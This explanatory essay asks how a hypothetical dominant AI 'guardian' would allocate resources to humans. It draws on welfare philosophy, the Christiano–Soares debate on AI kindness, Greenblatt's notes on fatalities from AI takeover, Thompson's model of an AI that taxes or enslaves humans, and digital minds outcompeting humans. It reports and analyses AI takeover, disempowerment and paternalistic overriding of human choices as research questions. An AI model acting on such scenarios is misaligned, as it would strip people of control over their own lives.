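# How an AI guardian would allocate resources to humans and decide what their welfare requires

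## What an AI guardian would have to decide

An AI guardian is a dominant artificial intelligence that controls the resources humans depend on and provides for them. Nobody has built one. The idea comes up in writing about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task, usually as one of the better outcomes, in which the AI takes control but is benevolent. Even a benevolent guardian would have to decide how much people get, in what form, and what counts as their doing well. Parents, charities and welfare offices make smaller versions of these decisions every day, but people refused by a guardian would have no other provider to try, unlike a family turned away by one charity.

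A guardian would decide for itself who gets what, whereas an AI that takes orders leaves that decision to whoever gives them. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, sets out his distinctions between three kinds of AI. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long range. A guardian is a sovereign that holds the resources and uses them to look after people. Not every sovereign does this, since an AI that worked in an office on its own initiative would also count as one. Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is a fine one. If a genie's owner told it to take care of everybody, the order would be so broad that the genie would have to make every decision a guardian makes.

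The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures for humans and AI, three of which contain a guardian. Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The AI has a subtle definition of human flourishing and, because people differ, has divided the Earth into themed sectors. A religious person can live in a pious sector, while someone else can spend a week learning physics in the knowledge sector, the weekend in the hedonistic sector and a few days at a beach resort in the wildlife sector. Each sector makes its own laws, but a few global rules ban harming others, making weapons, evading surveillance and building a rival superintelligence. Disease, poverty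 and crime have gone, but many people are still dissatisfied. They have no say in where humanity is heading, some want to have as many children as they please, some resent the surveillance, and some find their lives hollow.

Tegmark's protector god maximises human happiness too, but it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Hiding limits how much and how quickly it can help, because its help has to pass for luck or human effort. Tegmark's zookeeper keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. His "enslaved god" has similar powers but is not a guardian, because humans confine it and use what it produces for good or ill.

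### Five decisions

Tegmark's sketches are vivid about daily life and thin on the accounts. How much of its resources does the dictator spend on the sectors, and who gets the beach in August? Any scheme of provision, generous or mean, has to fix five things:

1. The total budget for humans, as against everything else the guardian might do with its resources.
2. The welfare measure, meaning the quantity the guardian uses to compare how well people are doing.
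3. The form of provision: goods, money, rights or land.
4. The rule for dividing the budget among people.
5. Who can revise the result, and by what procedure.

The five questions depend on one another. A guardian that counts only pleasant experience as welfare might need few resources, because pleasant experience may take little to produce. The form of provision also reflects a judgement about welfare. A guardian that hands out food and medicine has decided that people need them, whereas giving money lets recipients decide what they need. Rights and land give people something to hold over time, though under a guardian a right is only as secure as the guardian's willingness to respect it. Leaving one of the five questions open still produces an answer in practice. For example, if people may simply ask for things and there is no rule for dividing them, the things go to whoever asks first.

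Revision determines whether a mistake in the other four decisions can be corrected. In the benevolent dictator's world, people can rewrite the laws of their own sector but not the global bans. Bostrom counts a stable and repressive world regime among the gravest dangers of the future, because nobody could ever undo it. One partial remedy he considers is a preview, in which the AI describes what it will do before it acts. The notes in *Superintelligence 15* argue that because the future is large and complicated, the AI has to summarise it, and people can object only to the details it mentions. An AI that doesn't realise it is wrong about what people value will not know which details to mention.

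### Three views of what is good for a person

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. It is narrower than value in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Welfare also differs from wealth, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) classes as an instrumental good, valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers mostly sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this classification standard, though it argues for a broader one.

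Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, and longer or more intense experiences count for more. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), who asked readers of *The Experience Machine* to imagine a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience they choose. The user floats in a tank, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to select her experiences for the next two. Nozick thought people would not plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing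 them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has long been in a tank is courageous or kind. Third, the machine limits them to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. If people are right to refuse, then something matters in a life besides how it feels from the inside, and hedonism is false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* includes status quo bias and failures of imagination among the later challenges to the thought experiment. People may refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they already have, or because they fail to imagine forgetting that they plugged in. These doubts are fair, and they weaken the inference from "people refuse" to "people are right to refuse". They apply less to another of Nozick's examples, from 1989, because nobody in it has to leave their present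 life. Few parents would want their child to have a very satisfying life in which the admiring critics snicker in private, the spouse is unfaithful and the loving children are pretending, even if the child never found out.

Nozick told his readers to ignore the question of who would service the experience machines. In the 1989 version, he supposed that "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide them. An AI guardian would be well suited to providing and servicing the machines, and a hedonist guardian would seriously consider putting people in the tank, since it is safe and takes up hardly any land. Nozick also considered putting everyone in the same tank with a shared, coordinated illusion, which he found less objectionable but still objectionable.

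On the preference view, welfare consists in getting what one wants, or would want if informed. A want is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whatever the person feels, so the tank fails the would-be novelist, who wanted to write a novel and has not written one. The standard objection is that people can be disappointed when they get what they want, because they wanted it on bad information or in a passing mood. The usual reply is to count only the wants a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. This deals with many of the bad cases, but it gives authority to whoever works out what those wants would be, in this case the guardian. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI's goal, applies a similar approach to the whole of humanity. Nozick had a more basic objection to the preference view. He held that people desire a connection with reality because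 it is important, and that it would be important even if they did not desire it.

That puts him close to the objective list view, on which some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. The objection to this view is that a guardian could give someone friends, knowledge and accomplishments and conclude that her life was going very well, even if she cared about none of them. Someone also has to write the list. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should have the authority to define flourishing, and by what procedure. Existing lists differ. The psychologist Martin Seligman's has positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes flourishing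 as a "governing objective function" for AI systems, names well-being, agency, meaning, social trust, creativity, health and the capacity to live a life one has reason to value.

All three views recommend much the same help for someone who is hungry, ill and in pain, so a charity with a small budget can often ignore the dispute. A guardian that has already ended hunger and disease would have to address it, because the views disagree about most of the requests that remain.

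### The climber's request

Suppose a woman who has spent her life climbing dangerous mountains asks the guardian for ropes, boots and oxygen so she can continue.

A hedonist guardian would decide whether to let someone climb mountains by weighing the pleasure she would gain against the pleasure she could lose by dying. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary year gives her 10 units of pleasure, net of pain, and that she has 40 years left. A season's climbing adds 3 units and carries a 1 in 100 chance of killing her. The expected loss is 0.01 × 400, or 4 units, so the guardian refuses. At a risk of 1 in 200, the expected loss falls to 2 units and the guardian agrees. If the guardian's medicine gives her 400 years instead of 40, even a 1 in 1,000 risk carries an expected loss of 4 units, and the guardian refuses again. The better such a guardian is at keeping people alive and content, the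 less danger it can allow them. Whatever the risk of the real climb, it would rather offer her a simulated one with the same cold, fear and elation and no chance of death.

A guardian that follows the preference view turns down the simulation on her behalf because she wants to climb the real mountain. On the simplest version of the view, it gives her the equipment. But she may also want to see her grandchildren grow up, and the guardian then has to weigh the two wants by their strength and perhaps by how long each will last. On the informed version, it asks whether she would still want to climb if she properly understood the accident figures. An experienced mountaineer probably would, but a beginner who had seen one film about Everest might not, in which case the guardian would answer the same request from each of them differently.

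If a guardian uses an objective list, its judgment depends on what the list includes and how the items are weighted. Climbing does well on all five of Seligman's items, which don't include health. On the list in *Optimising for Flourishing*, agency and meaning count in favor of the climb, and health counts against it. A list without weights doesn't settle whether the climb is good for the climber, so the guardian would decide that itself by choosing the weights.

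Refusing her for her own sake would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. An ordinary shopkeeper who declines to sell her a rope hardly interferes, since she can buy one next door. But if the guardian controls all the rope, its refusal amounts to a ban. A guardian can therefore be paternalist through its choice of what to stock, without any enforcement. Defenders of paternalism argue that people make mistakes in their own choices, while critics respond that those protecting them also make mistakes. *Positive Alignment* raises the hard case for AI systems, where the AI's assessment of a person's long-term flourishing conflicts sharply with her stated preferences.

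The guardian could avoid ruling on her case by giving her money, or a fixed share of resources, and letting her spend it on ropes. It would still have to decide how large the share is, whether to rescue her if she falls, and whether the rescue comes out of her share or everybody's.

### Measuring one life and comparing two

A guardian could not measure welfare directly, so it would use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare, such as income or answers to questionnaires about life satisfaction. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well being*, people often use measures of health as indicators of welfare, including the quality-adjusted life year. This counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as some fraction, so ten years at 0.7 count as seven. A guardian that used this measure for the climber would count every broken leg but not the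 value of reaching the summit. That omission does modest harm when a hospital uses the measure to compare two treatments, but it would do a great deal of harm if a very capable system tried to make the total as large as possible, because keeping everyone indoors might be a very effective way to do that.

*Optimising for Flourishing* similarly objects that the usual measures of success are intermediate variables rather than ultimate human outcomes, and proposes a multidimensional set of "Flourishing Metrics" instead. A broader measure leaves out less, but trust and creativity still need proxies, and anyone who wants a single number to maximise must decide how much creativity makes up for a given loss of health.

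The timing of happiness is a complication even within one life. Nozick suggested graphing a person's happiness over the years. If two lives have the same total happiness but one rises and the other falls, most people would choose the one that rises, and he thought they would even give up some happiness to get it. If he is right, total happiness is an incomplete measure of how good a life is, and a guardian could make people's lives worse by giving them everything on the first day, because that would leave little room for improvement.

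Comparing two people is harder. Suppose Ada is ill and stands at 10 on the guardian's scale, and each unit of some resource raises her by 1. Ben is well, stands at 40, and gains 3 from each unit. The guardian has ten units to divide. Suppose also that the scores record only what each person prefers and how strongly, relative to their own other preferences. Then the guardian could divide all of Ben's numbers by five and still describe his choices accurately. He would now stand at 8 and gain 0.6 from each unit, and nothing in his behaviour could show which set of numbers was right. Yet a guardian that maximizes the total score would give all ten units to Ben under the first set and all ten to Ada under the second.

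| Rule for dividing ten units | Ben's original scale | Ben's scale divided by five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | Ada 5, Ben 5 | Ada 5, Ben 5 |
| Greatest total welfare | Ada 0, Ben 10 | Ada 10, Ben 0 |
| Raise whoever is worst off | Ada 10, Ben 0 | Ada 2.5, Ben 7.5 |

Only the equal-shares rule gives the same allocation after the change, because it doesn't depend on welfare, so Ada's illness makes no difference to it either. The guardian could fix the scales by setting everyone's worst possible life at 0 and best possible life at 1. That convention is workable, but it amounts to a moral principle that the distance between the worst and the best counts the same for each person. More data about Ada and Ben could show what the resource does for Ada's illness, or how reliably Ben's answers predict his choices, but it would not establish that principle. Nor would it settle how much a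 gain to one of them should count against a gain to the other, or whether the worse off should come first.

Even if pleasures have real intensities that a good enough brain scanner could compare, as a hedonist may argue, someone would still have to decide what the scanner should look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an old worry that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo share no single feeling of pleasantness. Some philosophers also doubt that one account of welfare fits everyone, and have proposed separate accounts for adults and children, or for people with and without disabilities. A guardian that agreed would also have to decide how much welfare on one account equals a given amount on another.

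### What stays scarce

Enough wealth would make allocation much less contentious, but only for some goods. The guardian could give Ada and Ben all the bread and medicine they ask for, and probably the houses too.

Land on Earth is limited. The planet has roughly 149 million square kilometres of it, or a little under two hectares for each person now alive, including Antarctica and the deserts. Desirable land, such as warm coastline, is much scarcer. A guardian could build copies of a favourite valley elsewhere, but a copy would not satisfy people who want the valley where their grandparents are buried. Attention is also limited, because each person has only so many hours to listen to others. A guardian could not manufacture a particular friend's company or a human audience for someone's novel. It could supply artificial listeners, but that brings back Nozick's question about contact with reality.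 Status is scarcer still, since only one climber can be the first up a given face, and an honour loses its distinction if everyone receives it.

Even if medicine removed the limit on lifespan, people would disagree about how long lives should be. Longer lives on a fixed area of land leave less room for new people, which would matter to the inhabitants of Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship who want more children. It is also unclear whether a longer life is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's arithmetic, the oyster's life is the better choice if it is long enough. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. A guardian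 that could extend lives indefinitely, and needed fewer resources to sustain quiet lives than full ones, would have to decide whether a long, quiet life is better than a shorter, fuller one.

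## A guardian that cares about humans only slightly

Tegmark's benevolent dictator and protector god both care a great deal about people. An AI could care far less and still keep everyone alive, because the resources it gives humans depend on how much it controls as well as how much it cares. If it used the energy of a whole star, it could feed everyone in the world with a tiny fraction of that energy.

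Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument of this kind in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had argued that an AI will not value the flourishing of other minds unless its makers succeed in giving it that value. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to a further idea he found in the post, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it did not.

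### Kindness as a share of resources

Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He meant agents that already exist and are too weak to bargain or retaliate, such as cows in a world run by humans. He thought humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on respecting the preferences of such creatures, though only a small part of that would go to cows. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He saw no good reason to be so confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we have observed.

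Christiano's positive argument was that a mind with many separate preferences has many chances for one of them to concern weak agents, and that neither evolution nor AI training does much to remove a preference that uses only a trillionth of the mind's resources. Yudkowsky had answered that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if ten unrelated accidents each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have accidents of their own. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so if kindness makes the AI do even slightly worse in training, the training may eventually remove it.

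Both sides reason from a sample of one species, and Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. An agent can be willing to spend a trillionth of its wealth on someone and still spend it on something similar to what they wanted, but not the same.

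### Which preferences count

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. His main objection was that "satisfying preferences" can mean many things. The AI could go by what people say they want, by what their choices reveal, or by what they would want after much more thought, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Soares expected most possible readings to turn out badly for the people.

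One of his examples is an AI that spends its trillionth on granting wishes. It does exactly what each person asks, and only the most careful and conscientious people manage to stay alive and well. His other example is an AI that satisfies a baby's preferences. It might not let the baby grow up, because the baby has no opinion about adulthood and the adult it would become doesn't exist yet. Giving the baby milk, warmth and company for ever might satisfy every preference it had.

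Christiano thought this made helping people look much harder than it is. Someone who wants to help a group of creatures and learns that they hate the proposed help will normally try something else. He said some utilitarians might go ahead without asking, but most people would ask the beneficiaries and, on learning that they don't want to be murdered, would not murder them. In practice, respecting preferences usually includes respecting autonomy and self-determination. An AI could do this without extrapolating anybody's volition.

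Soares answered that the creatures might not hate the help. They might agree to every step and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a widower asks the guardian to dull his grief. It works, so he asks it to dull his worry about his children, and a year later his interest in other people generally. The guardian consults him each time and he is always pleased with the last change, but the result would have horrified him when he made the first request. Soares's own example was teenagers, who often hold foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

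Christiano's reply works well against a guardian that forces something on people they can recognise as bad. It helps less with the widower, because the guardian has to decide whether his earlier or later self has the final say, and not at all with the baby, whom nobody can consult. However, Christiano was mainly defending the claim that a slightly kind AI would not do something to people that they regard as being as bad as death, and asking them may be enough for that. He and Soares did not settle how likely an AI is to care in the ordinary way Christiano described. Christiano thought it a fairly natural way for a mind to turn out. Soares thought "grant all their wishes within a budget" might arise naturally but was much more sceptical of "do right by them". Soares had mostly expected an AI with stray goals to kill people, but the exchange moved him slightly towards expecting it to keep them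 around and warp them.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and list ways in which this could still go wrong:

- The AI grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, and somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
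- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they come to resent them.
- It digitises everyone's brain to save matter and leaves the results alone in a simulation, where the first person to master the environment becomes a permanent dictator.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In each case the budget is ample, and the harm comes from another of the guardian's decisions, such as who counts or whether anybody can revise the arrangement. Regularly consulting people would prevent the rule of 2020s values if the AI acted on their answers, but it would not prevent the dictatorship, because an AI that leaves people alone does not step in when one of them seizes control.

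Another participant in the original discussion asked why a well-meaning but clumsy power couldn't leave the weaker species alone. That is good advice for ordinary neighbours, but a guardian that has taken over the Sun can follow it only by giving up some sunlight, because people left with none will freeze.

### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculated how much sunlight a superintelligence would lose by sparing Earth's share. He imagined one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, and considers leaving a gap so that light still reaches Earth. It would lose the fraction of sunlight that Earth intercepts. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The fraction is therefore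 R²/(4d²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little under half a billionth.

Yudkowsky compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would barely notice the loss, but he won't give the money away for a goal he doesn't care about. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He agreed that sparing humans would take few resources, but that alone doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. He noted that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going, which is far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth. He and Christiano disagree about whether the AI would want to use those resources on humans.

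Suppose the guardian cares about humans just enough to give them a trillionth of its resources. If it had the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, humans would get 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, or about 46 kilowatts for each of 8.3 billion people.

| What each person gets | Watts per person | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough to run a human body | 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Present human energy use | about 2,400 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
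| An equal part of a trillionth of the Sun | 46,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| An equal part of the sunlight reaching Earth | 21 million | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly twenty times the power people use now and about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives. It would support a comfortable life indoors. If crops under lamps turn 1% of the light into food, feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts of light, which leaves most of each person's share for other uses. But it would not keep the planet's surface habitable. With 1/450 of its present sunlight and no other source of warmth, Earth would cool to about 55 degrees above absolute zero, and the nitrogen in the air would freeze.

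So the guardian needs to know whether people's welfare requires a living Earth or only energy, and the answer changes the resources required by a factor of 450. A hedonist guardian would choose the shelter if life inside it felt as good. On the preference view, the shelter would not be enough for the climber who wants a real mountain, or for the many people who never climb but still want forests and open sky to exist. An AI that is kind at the level of a trillionth can provide what the hedonist view requires, but it cannot provide what the preference view requires unless it holds much more than one star.

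### A trillionth of the reachable universe

The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach, contains a great many stars. *A Map of the Universe*, a cosmology paper, estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass around 2 × 10²¹ stars. A trillionth of them is 2 billion, or one for every four people. It also estimates that the average star gives off about a twentieth as much blue light as the Sun. If the same ratio holds for total light output, those 2 billion stars give off as much light as about 100 million Suns. That is some 200 million billion times the sunlight Earth receives, so the factor of 450 would no longer matter.

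However, the AI does not yet have those stars when it decides what to do with Earth. It has one solar system and wants to expand. Sparing Earth means giving up some sunlight and also expanding more slowly, because the AI can't boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also thought leaving Earth habitable would mean a delay of about a month. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, might take a trillionth or less. He calls the notes low-effort and the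 topic very speculative.

A rough calculation shows why a delay sacrifices so little. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the furthest that anything leaving today at the speed of light could ever travel as about 16.6 billion light years. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 divided by 16.6 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the reachable volume. A month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Both figures are well under Greenblatt's billionth.

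An AI willing to give up exactly a trillionth of the reachable universe for humans would delay its expansion by about two days. If sparing Earth requires a month's delay, the AI would have to be willing to give up about fifteen times as much. Otherwise it would go ahead with the expansion and use the trillionth on something that takes fewer resources, such as a shelter or uploads, perhaps adding a couple of billion stars once it had them. People could end up with far more energy than they could use and no Earth. The outcome for humans therefore depends on the order in which the AI acquires resources as well as the size of their share.

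Greenblatt considers both the shelter and the uploads real possibilities. He counts uploading someone as death if they would object to it on reflection, but not if they would be fine with it, even though the energy use is the same in both cases. Christiano also thought the size of the share affected whether people kept their bodies. At a trillionth, he took seriously the possibility that an AI would store people's brains and run them later, but at a billionth he did not think people had to die.

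### When slight caring buys nothing

All these calculations rest on the assumption that an AI which cares slightly about humans will devote a slight share of its resources to them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes called this a fallacy. Suppose saving Earth requires giving up one galaxy out of billions. The share is tiny, but the AI still loses a whole galaxy, and it will do this only if it prefers Earth to whatever else it could have done with that galaxy. The commenter's analogy was a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If both fruits sell for the same price, she buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

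Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent sets aside a fraction of its resources for a purpose and keeps to that fraction even after learning that it has far more than it thought. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of all matter would not spare humans, but he thought people often show the other kind of caring. Even fairly utilitarian people, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Several commenters doubted that a superintelligence would share this trait. Greenblatt later estimated, as a guess, about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on it. By the arithmetic above, an AI at that threshold would accept a delay of about six months.

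If the guardian reserves a fixed fraction of its resources for people, they get more as its wealth grows, regardless of what else it could do with those resources. If it instead gives each star to whichever use it values most, people may get nothing even though it sincerely prefers them alive, particularly if it could use the same star for digital minds.

Greenblatt also describes ways in which an AI willing to give something up for humans might still not do so. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a heavy loss. AIs racing one another might be unable to accept any delay, though a single dominant guardian would not have this problem. An AI might also never get round to helping. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have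 the same weakness.

### A ruler that cares only about output

An AI might also keep people alive because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc, for example to make paperclips, and humans produce zinc. In the version closest to a guardian, the AI has no rival, and humans cannot punish it or flee.

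Each period it can trade for the zinc, steal all of it, or tax, which means taking some and giving nothing in return. Stealing brings in the most at first, an amount S. But people who have lost everything have little reason to produce much again, so from then on the AI gets only a smaller amount, s. Taxing brings in a middling amount, T, every period, because it leaves people enough to make further production worthwhile. Trading pays the AI least, so it never trades. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience: a unit of zinc next period is worth δ units now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Rearranging, the AI taxes if

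δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. The AI then taxes if δ is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 600 and stealing 280. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would behave like a rational autocrat rather than a bandit.

In Thompson's model, the AI leaves people enough to keep them producing. He extends this to outright enslavement, where a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output over the long run, and would avoid torture if torture lowered output. The AI could seem to be running a welfare programme without measuring anyone's welfare. The humans in the model have payoffs, and they prefer being taxed to being robbed, but the AI ignores these payoffs when it chooses. If exhausted, frightened workers produced as much zinc as contented ones at the same cost,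 the AI would have no reason to prefer either. The amount it leaves people depends on their productivity, not their need. A miner too ill to work again needs more than before, but this AI has no reason to give him anything unless neglecting him discourages the others. Christiano's slightly kind AI would give his welfare at least some weight.

People would also keep less if something else could do their work with fewer resources. Thompson argues that even an AI better than humans at everything would gain from leaving zinc to them, because it could put its processing power to better use. Yudkowsky illustrates this principle, called comparative advantage, with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. One is faster at both, yet each saves labour by specialising and trading. He points out that the principle assumes both parties continue to exist. It did not protect horses when cars arrived,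 because a horse's work could be worth less than the hay it ate.

Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, gave figures in an interview with Rob Wiblin that suggest how strong the competition could be. He takes the human brain's 20 watts and the body's 100 watts as proof that machines could be that efficient. A trillionth of the Sun's output would give each person 46 kilowatts, which at that efficiency could instead run 2,300 artificial minds of human ability or 460 human-sized robots. In Thompson's model, the AI can tax, steal or trade, but it can't replace the miners. If it could, patience might make matters worse for humans, because a patient AI would be more willing to pay the upfront cost of building the replacements.

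Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans might bribe it to stop. To do so, they would have to own something the AI wanted and could not simply take, and people who depend on a guardian for everything own no such thing.

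## Sharing resources with digital minds that gain more from them

A guardian that cares equally about everyone's welfare could leave humans with less than a guardian that cares only slightly about humans. The slightly kind guardian may set aside a trillionth of its resources for people. An impartial guardian that wants as much total welfare as possible gives each resource to whoever gains the most from it. If it can build digital minds, which run on computers and may have welfare, humans may never gain the most.

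The philosopher Frank Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, starts from Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that turns resources into welfare so efficiently that maximising total welfare means giving it everything. Nozick used the monster as an objection to utilitarianism. Hong agrees that sacrificing humanity to it would be wrong, and he looks for a theory that explains why while treating only welfare as valuable. He doesn't dismiss rights or other values, but he wants people who reject them to also have a reason to preserve humanity.

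Nobody knows whether a digital mind could have welfare, and Hong sets this doubt aside by assumption. Even with the doubt, a guardian might favor the digital mind if its possible gain were large enough. If the guardian put the chance of welfare at 1%, and thought a digital mind with welfare would gain 1,000 times as much as a human from the same resources, it would expect ten times as much welfare from giving them to the digital mind.

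### How a digital mind could gain more

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting welfare from resources. It describes nine ways a digital mind could become one, several of which don't depend on any particular view of welfare. Computing hardware will probably become much cheaper than keeping a brain and body alive. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It can also multiply as fast as people build computers to run the copies.

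If welfare depends on pleasure, as hedonists hold, an engineer could increase a digital mind's welfare by leaving out the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure, and perhaps by making its pleasures more intense. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Engineered pleasures might be as intense as the worst human pains.

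On the preference view, the engineer could build minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. If unreasonable wants don't count, as some philosophers hold, the engineer could give the minds close analogues of human wants, including love and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality. On an objective-list view, a digital mind could still be better off than any human, because it could have more knowledge, greater achievements or more deep friendships. Whichever view the climber's guardian held, it could produce more welfare by running digital minds than by making her ropes.

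*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims. The first is that one digital mind might gain more from resources than one human, and the second is that digital minds might outweigh humans only collectively, because there are so many of them. The difference matters because a guardian could prevent collective outweighing by limiting the number of copies.

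### What the standard theories recommend

Hong supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. The same resources would then produce 1,000 times as much welfare. He asks whether a future population would be better if the ten digital minds took the place of one happy human. If the answer is always yes, the guardian can repeat the swap until no humans are left, and each swap will be an improvement.

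Each swap is an improvement under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, because it raises the total by 999. It is also an improvement under the average view. In a population of 100 humans, the first swap raises average welfare from 1 to about 11, and later swaps raise it further.

Prioritarianism helps humans by giving extra weight to the worse off, but at least two versions of it still favor replacing one human with ten digital minds. A simple version takes the square root of each individual's welfare before adding. The human then counts for 1 and each digital mind for 10 instead of 100, so the ten digital minds together count for 100. Hong also considers a version that gives no weight to welfare above the best human level, but ten minds at that level still count for more than one human.

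Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life, so a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds that level. With Hong's numbers, the swap is an improvement unless the critical level is above 111. At that level, even the digital minds' lives count as bad, and the best population has no one in it.

The exception is a strong person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Creating a digital mind doesn't make it better off, so the swap is no improvement. But on this view the swap isn't a loss either. Hong argues that the two populations must be incomparable, because if they were equally good, making one of the new digital minds happier would make its population better than the original, although nobody in the original would have gained. The view also creates a problem for ordinary environmental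 policy. Suppose conservation would give future people excellent lives, while exploitation would benefit people now but lead to different future people with mediocre lives. Exploitation is worse for nobody, since the people with mediocre lives would not otherwise have existed. Weaker person-affecting views avoid this result by also counting total welfare, which can then justify the swap.

Hong compares possible future populations. People already alive are in a stronger position, because they lose something if a guardian stops feeding them. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the person-affecting complications no longer apply once the digital minds also exist, since they are then actual beings who could gain from what humans have.

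### A separate account for each group

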